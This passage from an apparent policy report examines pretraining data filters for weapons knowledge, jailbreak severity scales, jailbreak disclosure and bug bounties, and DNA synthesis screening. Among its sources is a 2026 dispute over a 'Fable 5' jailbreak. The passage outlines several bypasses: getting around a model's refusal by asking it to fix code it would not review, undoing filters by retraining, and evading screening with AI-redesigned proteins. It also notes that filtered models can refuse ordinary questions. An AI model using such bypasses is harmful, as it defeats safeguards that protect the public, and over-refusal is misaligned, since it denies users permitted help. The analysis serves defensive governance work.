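Their first stage was a keyword list. A language model extracted key terms from about 24,000 documents on the stand-in subject. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same project, reports that the final list had about 6,000 terms. A program then searched more than 400 million documents for these terms and approved any document with fewer than two. This plain text search needs no AI model and cleared about 92% of the documents in the main phase of training.

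In the second stage, a small classifier scores each document the keyword search flagged by how likely it is to be about the unwanted subject. A newspaper report on an outbreak and a laboratory protocol might both contain two listed terms, but only the protocol should get a high score. The developer removes every document above a chosen score.

Filtering can leave less science in the training data, which may make the model worse at science in general. O'Brien and colleagues therefore replaced the documents removed from the last phase of training, which uses higher-quality text, with documents that the keyword search had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

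The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. Testing whether a filter works takes much more computation, because each test means training a new model from scratch.

### How long filtered models resisted retraining

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, using 550 billion tokens (word fragments) for each. They then gave the models a public multiple-choice test on the stand-in subject. A model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version that never shows the model all the options together.

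On that second version the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss on standard tests of subjects outside biology.

The strongest filter used only the keyword list and removed every document with enough listed terms. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the last phase. When the researchers added the classifier to the last phase, removals there fell to 5.0%, because the classifier labelled nearly half of the documents flagged by the keyword list as harmless.

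The researchers then simulated an attack by retraining the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards that developers add after training. Retraining on unrelated text undid one of those later safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

That is still only about one token of retraining for every 1,800 tokens of original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this amount of retraining is small in absolute terms, but they expect obtaining the text to be the main obstacle. The stand-in documents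 and test questions had cost their creators over $200,000, and genuine weapons material would be harder to assemble. If they are right, the filter's protection depends on that material staying scarce, which is a reason to be careful about who compiles it.

### Anthropic's experiment and OpenAI's reuse

Anthropic tested a filter for CBRN content in general. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of scoring documents, from matching names on a list to having Claude 3.5 Sonnet apply written rules. Sonnet was too expensive to run over all the data, so the researchers used a much smaller model, which they trained on labelled examples in the same way as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

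They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. On multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering reduced the model's lead over chance from 8.7 points to 5.8. Tests of chemistry, biology, code and general knowledge showed no significant drop.

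Anthropic describes the result as a 33% reduction, which is correct but makes the effect sound larger than it was. The unfiltered model had little weapons knowledge, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model with much more. Chen and colleagues also left retraining for future work.

The researchers tried adding Sonnet as a second step after the small model because it had been the most accurate classifier on a set of AI-written test documents. The filter was meant to lower scores on the dangerous questions, but the model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. This may be their most useful result for other companies, because a company that chose the two-step design for its test scores would otherwise have to pay for a training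 run to discover the problem.

OpenAI has reused CBRN filters, although only within the company. To filter the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, it used the filters from GPT-4o, a closed model it had released the year before.

It is unclear how well the filtering worked. O'Brien and colleagues noted in the same month that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

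### Smaller models, mixed results in 2026

Three later studies trained models from scratch to see how filtering's effect changes with model size, though all used smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues did.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents and also adjusted the model at regular intervals during training to make it worse at predicting some of the removed text.

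| | Largest model | Effect of the filter | Retraining needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | On medical text, removing tokens set the model back as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training computation. Removing documents was like a 30-fold cut. | 13 times as many tokens as for unlearning, which suppresses knowledge after training, or 1.5 times as many if the filter removed whole documents |
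| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | As models grew, filtered ones improved 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99% as much for other proteins. | About $80 of processor time |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion parameters | The model became worse at medicine and, to a lesser extent, at biology. Other subjects hardly changed. | 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, and 2.09 million with the extra suppression |

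Rathi and Radford, and Maiwald and colleagues, both find that filtering has a larger effect on larger models, mainly because the unfiltered models improve more with size. This is encouraging for frontier developers, although their models are far larger than any in the table.

The evidence on retraining is less encouraging. Rathi and Radford's document filter is the closest of these to the one in Deep Ignorance, but it withstood retraining only 1.5 times as long as unlearning did. Deep Ignorance had reported a more than tenfold advantage over its own comparison methods. The studies used different unlearning methods and subjects. They also defined recovery differently, since Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts medical text, which it may relearn sooner than it learns to answer hard questions. That probably also helps explain why Glarou and Jaggi needed so few tokens. Companies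 should not assume that a filter will withstand retraining ten times as long as the alternatives.

A filtered model must still learn which questions to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Removing only the medical tokens produced a model that distinguished the two better than an unfiltered model did. A company that combines document-level filtering with refusal training might therefore produce a model that refuses too much.

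### What comes back and what goes missing

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but the model can still use a document that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts, and filtered models answered them well when given research paper abstracts containing the answers. Disrupting the model's handling of the subject after training prevented it from using the abstracts this way, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied documents together.

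This limit may be less serious than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help. The model might still help by explaining the document or combining it with others, which the study's multiple-choice questions did not measure.

Retraining has also partly defeated a filter on Evo 2, a biological model that scientists use. Evo 2 learns from DNA sequences, and its developers excluded certain viruses from its training data. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that other researchers retrained it on data of the excluded kind and gave it a modest ability at one task involving a human virus. They conclude that filtering alone is not enough. Maiwald and colleagues caution that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so it is unclear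 how much of the lost ability came back.

Filters can also remove useful biology knowledge. At the largest model size that Glarou and Jaggi tested, filtering alone increased error on medical questions by 1.27 on their scale and on general questions by 0.03. Error on biology questions rose by 0.44, although the filter did not target biology. The filter removed a fifth of all the training text, far more than a weapons filter should need to. Even so, a weapons filter could remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need, because weapons-related virology overlaps with ordinary virology at least as much as medicine does with biology.

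Mistakes of this kind are also slow to correct. If a training-data filter removed too much chemistry, the company may have to wait for its next model to fix the problem, whereas it can change the cut-off the same day for a classifier that screens conversations and blocks too many chemists. The company also can't easily make an exception for a vetted scientist, since the knowledge is missing for everyone. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the dual-use material in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users.

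### What a rival would need to receive

A training-data filter should be easier to share between companies than a probe tied to one Claude model, because the filter works on ordinary text and doesn't depend on which model a company trains. A company could share its list of topics, its classifier or the documents it removed.

The topic list, like any shared definition, would leave most of the work to the recipient, and its wording would need to be exact. Chan and colleagues describe the viruses missing from Evo 2's data as those known to infect humans, while Maiwald and colleagues describe them as those that infect eukaryotes, which include all animals and plants. A company working from the second description would remove far more biological data than one working from the first.

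Sharing the classifier would save much more work, although the recipient should test it on its own data, given what happened to Anthropic's two-step filter. Theft would also be dangerous, because much training data comes from the public web and a person with a stolen classifier could use it to find dangerous pages there.

*Bergson* (2026) presents an open-source tool that estimates which tokens in a training set taught a model a given subject. In a trial on one of the Deep Ignorance models, removing the tokens it identified increased the model's error 21 times as much as removing tokens at random. A developer could use such estimates to keep more harmless text when filtering, but a record of the most instructive passages would be more sensitive than a record of whole documents.

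A rival could also use the removed documents to look for copies in its own data, train its own classifier or attempt the kind of suppression that Glarou and Jaggi tried. But these documents are the riskiest of the three to share.

### Why a list of removed documents is hazardous

Every document on such a list may already be public, but without the list, a would-be attacker has to find the few useful pages among hundreds of millions and judge which to trust. A good list would spare them both tasks.

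The more precise a filter is, the more hazardous its list of removed documents becomes. The strongest Deep Ignorance filter removed 8.4% of some 400 million documents, or about 34 million. A large share of them were probably harmless, so the list would be a poor guide to dangerous material. A filter precise enough to remove only 5,000 documents would do far less damage to a model's knowledge of ordinary biology, but anyone who obtained its list would have 5,000 documents that specialists thought worth hiding.

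Attackers could also use the list of removed documents to undo the filter. O'Brien and colleagues expect a shortage of good text to hold back people who want to retrain an open-weight model, and the removed documents are the text they would need. If several developers used the same filter, one leaked list could help attackers restore the missing knowledge in all of their models.

O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed "in an abundance of caution", even though these covered only a stand-in for weapons knowledge. EleutherAI explains that the group could be fairly open about its data and results because the stand-in subject was harmless. A company that filters out real weapons knowledge cannot be nearly as open.

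If the original data set is public, sharing a cleaned version instead of a filter would still reveal what was removed, because anyone could compare the two.

### Who could hold the documents

Researchers must already register and apply to the creators for access to the documents that O'Brien and colleagues used to build their keyword list. These modest controls may be enough for a harmless stand-in for weapons material, but the real material would need stricter ones.

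Any developer could have the topic list, while a trusted body such as a government AI safety institute kept the classifier and the documents. A developer would run the keyword search itself and submit only the flagged documents for scoring. For a data set as large as the one in Deep Ignorance, it would still have to hand over about 34 million documents, and companies guard the contents of their training data closely. The institute could instead run the classifier in a sealed system on the developer's own computers, so that the developer couldn't see the classifier and the institute couldn't see the training data. The Singapore contributors want similar infrastructure for outside audits of AI models and consider it technically possible.

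The developer would still learn which of its documents the classifier had flagged. The arrangement would therefore need to require the developer to delete those documents and keep no separate record of them, and include a way to check that it had done so.

Access would be hardest to arrange for some of the developers who need it most. A small team that releases open-weight models may have no biosecurity specialists, no secure facility and no relationship with a government institute. It could receive the topic list without much risk, but would have more work left to do than with any other part of the filter.

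### No known exchange between companies

There is no public record of two AI companies sharing a training-data filter for weapons knowledge. OpenAI reused its filter only internally, and Anthropic adapted its own method for its experiment. In a 2025 survey of its members' safety frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum found that only some mentioned removing dangerous material from training data.

Forum members may have exchanged filters privately. Filters don't fit any of the three categories in the forum's agreement, but they could be among the "enhanced safety protocols" that members have reportedly shared.

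A company could also adopt O'Brien and colleagues' published filtering code without telling anyone. The code provides a working design for a harmless stand-in subject, so the company would have to supply the weapons expertise itself.

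## A common scale for rating jailbreaks

AI companies can already share jailbreaks with one another under the forum's agreement, but they have had no agreed way to rate their severity. In June 2026, one of the most capable models on the market went offline for more than two weeks because Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a single jailbreak. The dispute was about hacking, not weapons, but it led to a draft industry scale that companies might one day extend to biology.

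### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber-defence programme. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* summarises news reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted the administration. On a call on June 12, Dario Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and posed less risk than a broad jailbreak would, but he did not persuade officials.

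That afternoon the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the company had received only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

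Officials gave a different account. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026). Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Others complained that Anthropic had released Fable before the government could set up a clearinghouse to review such models, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. Part of the dispute was therefore about Anthropic's conduct, which no severity scale would measure.

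The best outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security and apparently the only independent expert to have read Amazon's report. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she said the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted ones. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris thought this should never have triggered export controls, and she joined more than 100 security experts and executives in asking the government to lift them.

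Anthropic later compared Fable with other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code that exploited one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had a great deal to gain from this result, but Moussouris's reading of the report also supports it.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited two weeks of joint work to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flagged harmless coding requests more often, so the fix inconvenienced users even if the original flaw was trivial.

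### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a common scale for judging how severe a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The group included the company whose researchers had found the flaw.

In July Anthropic published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. They add up the scores to get a level. They may then raise the level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

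If the first of these, capability gain, is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it would score zero for capability gain.

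Amazon's finding would presumably also score zero, if Anthropic's tests are right. That score would be convenient for Anthropic, but the reasoning is fair, because blocking one model does little good if an attacker can get the same result from another. The scale would at least have drawn attention on June 12 to what other models could do. Officials might still have disputed the score, or acted because they no longer trusted Anthropic.

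### The forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

In autumn 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its own scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It has two categories, severity and likelihood, and four components that assessors score from 0 to 3. The table is based on Tom's Hardware's description of the framework.

| Category | Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer. | The model is about as capable at cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. |
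| Severity | Capability scope | The technique works for one action or target. | The technique works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. |
| Likelihood | Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model. | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort. |
| Likelihood | Ease of discovery | Finding the technique takes a lot of money, special access or specialised infrastructure. | Anyone can look it up. |

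Assessors combine the two categories into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the remaining scores, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find. The forum still expects companies to address a flaw that scores zero through ordinary measures, such as their platform policies.

Tom's Hardware calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. The components are nearly the same, with slightly different names. Capability gain now limits the rating at every level, whereas in Anthropic's draft it only stopped the scoring if it was zero. The forum also changed the criterion for the top capability gain score. Anthropic reserved its top score of 4 for expert-level output, or significant help to experts, with severe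 consequences if misused. The forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards, which takes account of jailbreaks that leave a model less capable.

The forum wants a standard that works across companies, but this version covers only cyber misuse. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the forum will try it on different jailbreaks and accept comments until December 21, 2026. It advises against relying on the scale in the meantime.

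Both drafts resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) recounts how organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, although the scores didn't show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker could reach it. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced CVSS scores as the basis for federal repair deadlines. A jailbreak score could mislead in a similar way, because the same technique might do little harm in a customer-service chatbot but a lot in an agent that controls a company's servers.

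Resilient Cyber also objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they own the scale that rates their models. It would prefer an existing standards organisation, such as OWASP, to own the scale. The author is a founding member of OWASP's AI scoring project, but the companies do have the conflict he describes.

### Scoring a cyber jailbreak and a biological one

A hypothetical cyber jailbreak gets a model to write malware and find some software flaws that other tools miss. Using it takes some skill, and testers with ordinary accounts took several weeks to discover it. A reasonable assessor might give it 2 for capability gain, 3 for scope, 1 for ease of deployment and 1 for ease of discovery, for a total of 7 out of 12 before applying the limits that capability gain sets on the rating.

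Suppose a second technique, equally hard to find and use, gets a model to answer advanced biology questions that its classifier should have blocked. This technique also scores 1 for discovery, but its other scores are harder to assign, starting with capability gain.

To measure the gain from the cyber jailbreak, testers can give other models the same code and see whether those models find the same flaws. Anthropic did this for its dispute in under three weeks. For the biological jailbreak, specialists could check within days whether the answers were already published, but that wouldn't show whether the model had made them usable. That might require an uplift study with novices, and the company can't leave the jailbreak unfixed for months while it waits for the results. Without those results, one specialist could reasonably score the gain at 0 and another at 3.

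The companies might also disagree about how much weight to give help for novices versus experts. One criterion in Anthropic's cyber draft is whether a jailbreak helps experts "and not only novices", but the companies' biological thresholds are mainly about novices. A jailbreak that let someone with little training do what any virologist can do could score low on the cyber scale while causing the harm the biological thresholds describe.

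The forum's scale also conflicts with OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological thresholds because it compares a jailbreak with whatever is available now, while the thresholds use a fixed baseline year. If last year's chatbots already gave the same biological help, the jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, but that help might still count as uplift under both companies' thresholds.

Scope and ease of deployment also mean something different in biology. The forum's scope score is higher for a jailbreak that works for unrelated kinds of attack. But a biological weapon takes many steps, so a jailbreak that helps with all of them for a single project could be worse than one that gives scattered help with several projects. The ease of deployment score could overstate the danger. A 3 means that a novice can run an automated attack in hacking. A novice might get answers about biology just as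 easily but would still have to do the laboratory work.

Finally, the worst outcome of a biological jailbreak is larger than that of a cyber one. Suppose the cyber jailbreak has a 10% chance of enabling an attack that costs $1 billion, and the biological one has a 0.1% chance of enabling an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost is $100 million for the first and $1 billion for the second. A scale that adds up small whole numbers could easily rank them the other way round, because the cyber attack is 100 times as likely. A software company can also repair the flaw an attacker used, whereas nobody can take back biological instructions that someone has read.

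Some of the cyber approach suits biology, especially the principle of judging a jailbreak by what it unlocks. Fable's biology filter originally blocked so much harmless material that a change in August cut the number of biology questions it diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Before that change, someone who got past the filter might have gained only help with understanding a blood test.

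*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposes an alternative that would cover biology from the start. It would rate a jailbreak by how many subjects it works on, whether it works in long tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could reproduce it. Two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, would run the process. They might know more about weapons than a company does, but they would face the same problem with the baseline, because CNAS also treats already-available capabilities as less serious.

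### Bug bounties and the dispute over disclosure

A good scale doesn't help if the person who finds a jailbreak can't report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue that finders often can't. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a research training programme, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

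In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic take reports of CBRN jailbreaks through bug bounties. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a winning prompt to get answers to five biology questions without triggering moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the biology bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

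These programmes accept only vetted applicants, who must sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even those it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that neither company shows participants the rubric it uses to grade submissions. They also argue that companies have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack.

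Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than about CBRN ones. After the Fable dispute, it set up an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks, which anyone can use without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the risk from CBRN jailbreaks is no smaller. Another possible reason is that a report of a biological jailbreak may contain hazardous answers, although that is a stronger reason to keep the answers secret than to hide the existence of a flaw.

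Developers have reasons to decide severity and deadlines themselves. Google has said fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on feedback buttons inside its products instead. A hurried fix can also block legitimate users, as Anthropic's new classifier did. Anthropic plans to match its response to the severity of each jailbreak and promises to start work immediately only on the most severe. An outside judge of a biological jailbreak would also need to see the dangerous answers, so more people would have access to them.

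Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable case partly supports this, since Anthropic produced a fix within three weeks when it had to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but want them to be free to describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a set period has passed. They also want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a company could keep control of the repair without being the only judge of how badly its safeguards had failed.

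### When one jailbreak works on several models

A common scale would be most useful when the same technique works at several companies. Companies currently disagree on what makes a jailbreak universal. A prompt that gets answers to four out of five dangerous biology questions would not be universal under the rules of OpenAI's bounty, which require all five, but it would be under FAR.AI's definition, which requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

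Using that definition, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models, combining publicly documented techniques. The attacks covered cyber misuse and explosives as well as CBRN. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. The zeros mean only that this method found no universal jailbreaks in those two models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that other researchers had found a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

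These differences create a problem for any scale based on capability gain, because the least protected model could lower the scores of jailbreaks at every other company. If an attacker can get Grok to answer a biology question for $58, a jailbreak that gets the same answer from Fable adds little to what the attacker can already do. The jailbreak would get a low score, and Anthropic would have less reason to fix it quickly.

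The reasoning becomes circular when a new technique works on three companies' models at once. Each company could say that the attacker gains nothing from its model, because the other two give the same answers. All three would then score the technique at zero, although nobody could have got those answers before the technique appeared. The forum could prevent this by having assessors assume that every affected model has already been fixed, and compare the jailbreak only with what attackers could still obtain without it.

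An older score from 0DIN, an AI bug-bounty programme, counts the affected companies directly. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 25% of the weight to the share of companies affected, 15% to the share of models, 30% to how many subjects the technique works on and 30% to the quality of the answers. In its example, a technique works on three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 80% quality, and scores 6.95 out of 10. If it worked on all five companies and all ten models, it would score 8.4. The formula has no term for capability gain, so it could give a high score to a technique that unlocked only harmless facts. The forum could instead keep its own rating and report the number of affected companies alongside it.

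A shared rating could also help companies agree on a deadline. Suppose Company A fixes a jailbreak in 3 days and lets its discoverer publish on day 10, but Company B needs 40 days. B's users could exploit the published technique for a month. B might not know about the flaw now, because it is unclear whether a researcher bound by A's non-disclosure agreement may tell B. A could warn B through the forum if both were members, but SpaceXAI, whose model did worst in FAR.AI's tests, is not a member.

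Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected company at once and set a limited period of secrecy while the companies fix it. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process but can't make a company respond.

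## Shared filters in gene synthesis and on online platforms

Companies that make DNA to order have already done roughly what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to do with jailbreaks. When researchers found a flaw that affected several screening tools, they told the tools' makers privately, helped fix it and only then published. Social media platforms have exchanged lists of banned files for even longer, and more recently began to share signals about abusive accounts. In both industries, critics and testers have had years to find weaknesses in shared filters.

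### How companies check a DNA order

A laboratory can order a gene online by sending a synthesis company the sequence of letters that describes it. The company builds the molecule and ships it. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule, whoever or whatever designed it.

Gene synthesis companies screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A specialist usually reviews any match, because harmless organisms share many genes with their dangerous relatives. The company checks that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the order. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the preparedness office of the US health department, extends this customer check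 to everyone who will receive a sequence of concern, including the scientist who will use it.

The customer check deals with much of the dual-use problem. If a vaccine laboratory and a stranger with a week-old email address both order part of the same toxin gene, no sequence filter could tell the orders apart, but the customer check lets the company ship the laboratory's order and refuse the stranger's. An AI company that knows nothing about its user has to guess the user's purpose from the wording of a prompt.

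Synthesis companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards. Its members follow a common protocol for screening sequences and customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). They compare each gene, and the protein it would produce, with a shared database of regulated pathogens. They also verify each customer's identity, turn down orders that raise concerns they can't resolve, and keep records for at least eight years. The protocol doesn't require members to use the same software, so two companies that follow it can flag different orders.

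The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That is a large share for a voluntary scheme, but a buyer whom a careful company rejects needs only one careless supplier, however small. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have not produced enough coverage or good enough screening, and cites several red-teaming studies in which testers obtained hazardous sequences. The institute campaigns for mandatory screening, but these tests are better evidence of how well screening works than the consortium's share of capacity, because they measure whether suppliers fill dangerous orders.

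### Free tools for small suppliers

A small supplier may skip screening because it can't afford to build a system. IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, offers a free, open-source tool called the Common Mechanism. It first checks an order for signs of known hazards, then checks whether the closest match is a regulated pathogen. Finally, it can clear a flag if it finds evidence that the matching part is harmless, such as that part being a gene nearly all living things share. The supplier gets a report and has to decide what to do.

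*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, lists two other free tools, SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano, and says low-cost tools have helped screening spread. SecureDNA uses cryptography to compare an order with its database without showing the order to the database's operators or the database to the supplier. This is close to the sealed system that would let a government institute check an AI company's training data, and it suggests that such a system can work at least for short sequences. Documents are harder to check because a filter has to judge what they are about.

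The Common Mechanism raises the same worry as an open-weight classifier, because attackers can study it on their own computers. But the case for releasing it is stronger, because an attacker who got an order past the software would still have to pass the customer check.

### The gap that AI-designed proteins exposed

Screening software has relied heavily on similarity to known hazards. AI protein-design tools can produce a protein that works much like a natural one but has a rather different sequence. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether screening would still recognise dangerous proteins after such a redesign. They used open-source software to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise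 online's *Study*.

The tools could not reliably detect the variants. One flagged only 23% of them, according to the news pages of *Science*, the journal that published the study. After the makers updated their software, the tools flagged 72% of the variants on average, and 97% of those most likely to keep the original protein's function. The average matters less, because it includes many designs that probably wouldn't work. But the team used computer predictions to judge which variants would work and did not make the proteins, so the 97% figure depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

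The repair took months of confidential work between competitors. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier report by the same team, describes it as a cross-sector effort. James Diggans of the synthesis company Twist Bioscience, who chairs the IGSC, and Kevin Flyangolts, founder of the screening company Aclid, helped write the *Science* paper. The project therefore included people who could repair the tools, which probably made the patch quicker to deploy. It also means that some of them helped assess repairs in which their companies had an interest.

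The team withheld its most sensitive data and methods from the published paper. IBBIS keeps them and decides which applicants may see which parts. This arrangement resembles the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers, except that an outside organization controls access. A screening company that wants to test its own tool can ask IBBIS, rather than a competitor, for the data.

Screening software will need more patches after this one. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that a significant future challenge is to predict which newly created proteins would be dangerous, since today's software screens for known ones. Chan and colleagues report that every AI agent tested in ABC-Bench outperformed the median human expert, including on a task about evading synthesis screening. They also cite a survey of biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classified as potentially dangerous were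 fully open source. Nobody can recall those tools, so most of the fixes will have to be made to the screening of DNA orders.

### What the AI companies asked Congress for

On June 3, 2026, a group of researchers, executives and former officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Signatories of the letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also signed, so Amazon is the only member of the Frontier Model Forum without a signatory. The letter had 69 signatories at publication, according to NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology, and dozens more people have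 signed since.

The letter calls for DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, to check both sequences and customers. It also asks suppliers to keep records of every order so that investigators could trace a threat that had evaded screening, even if no single sequence had looked suspicious. AI companies face a similar problem when a user spreads one project over many harmless-looking prompts.

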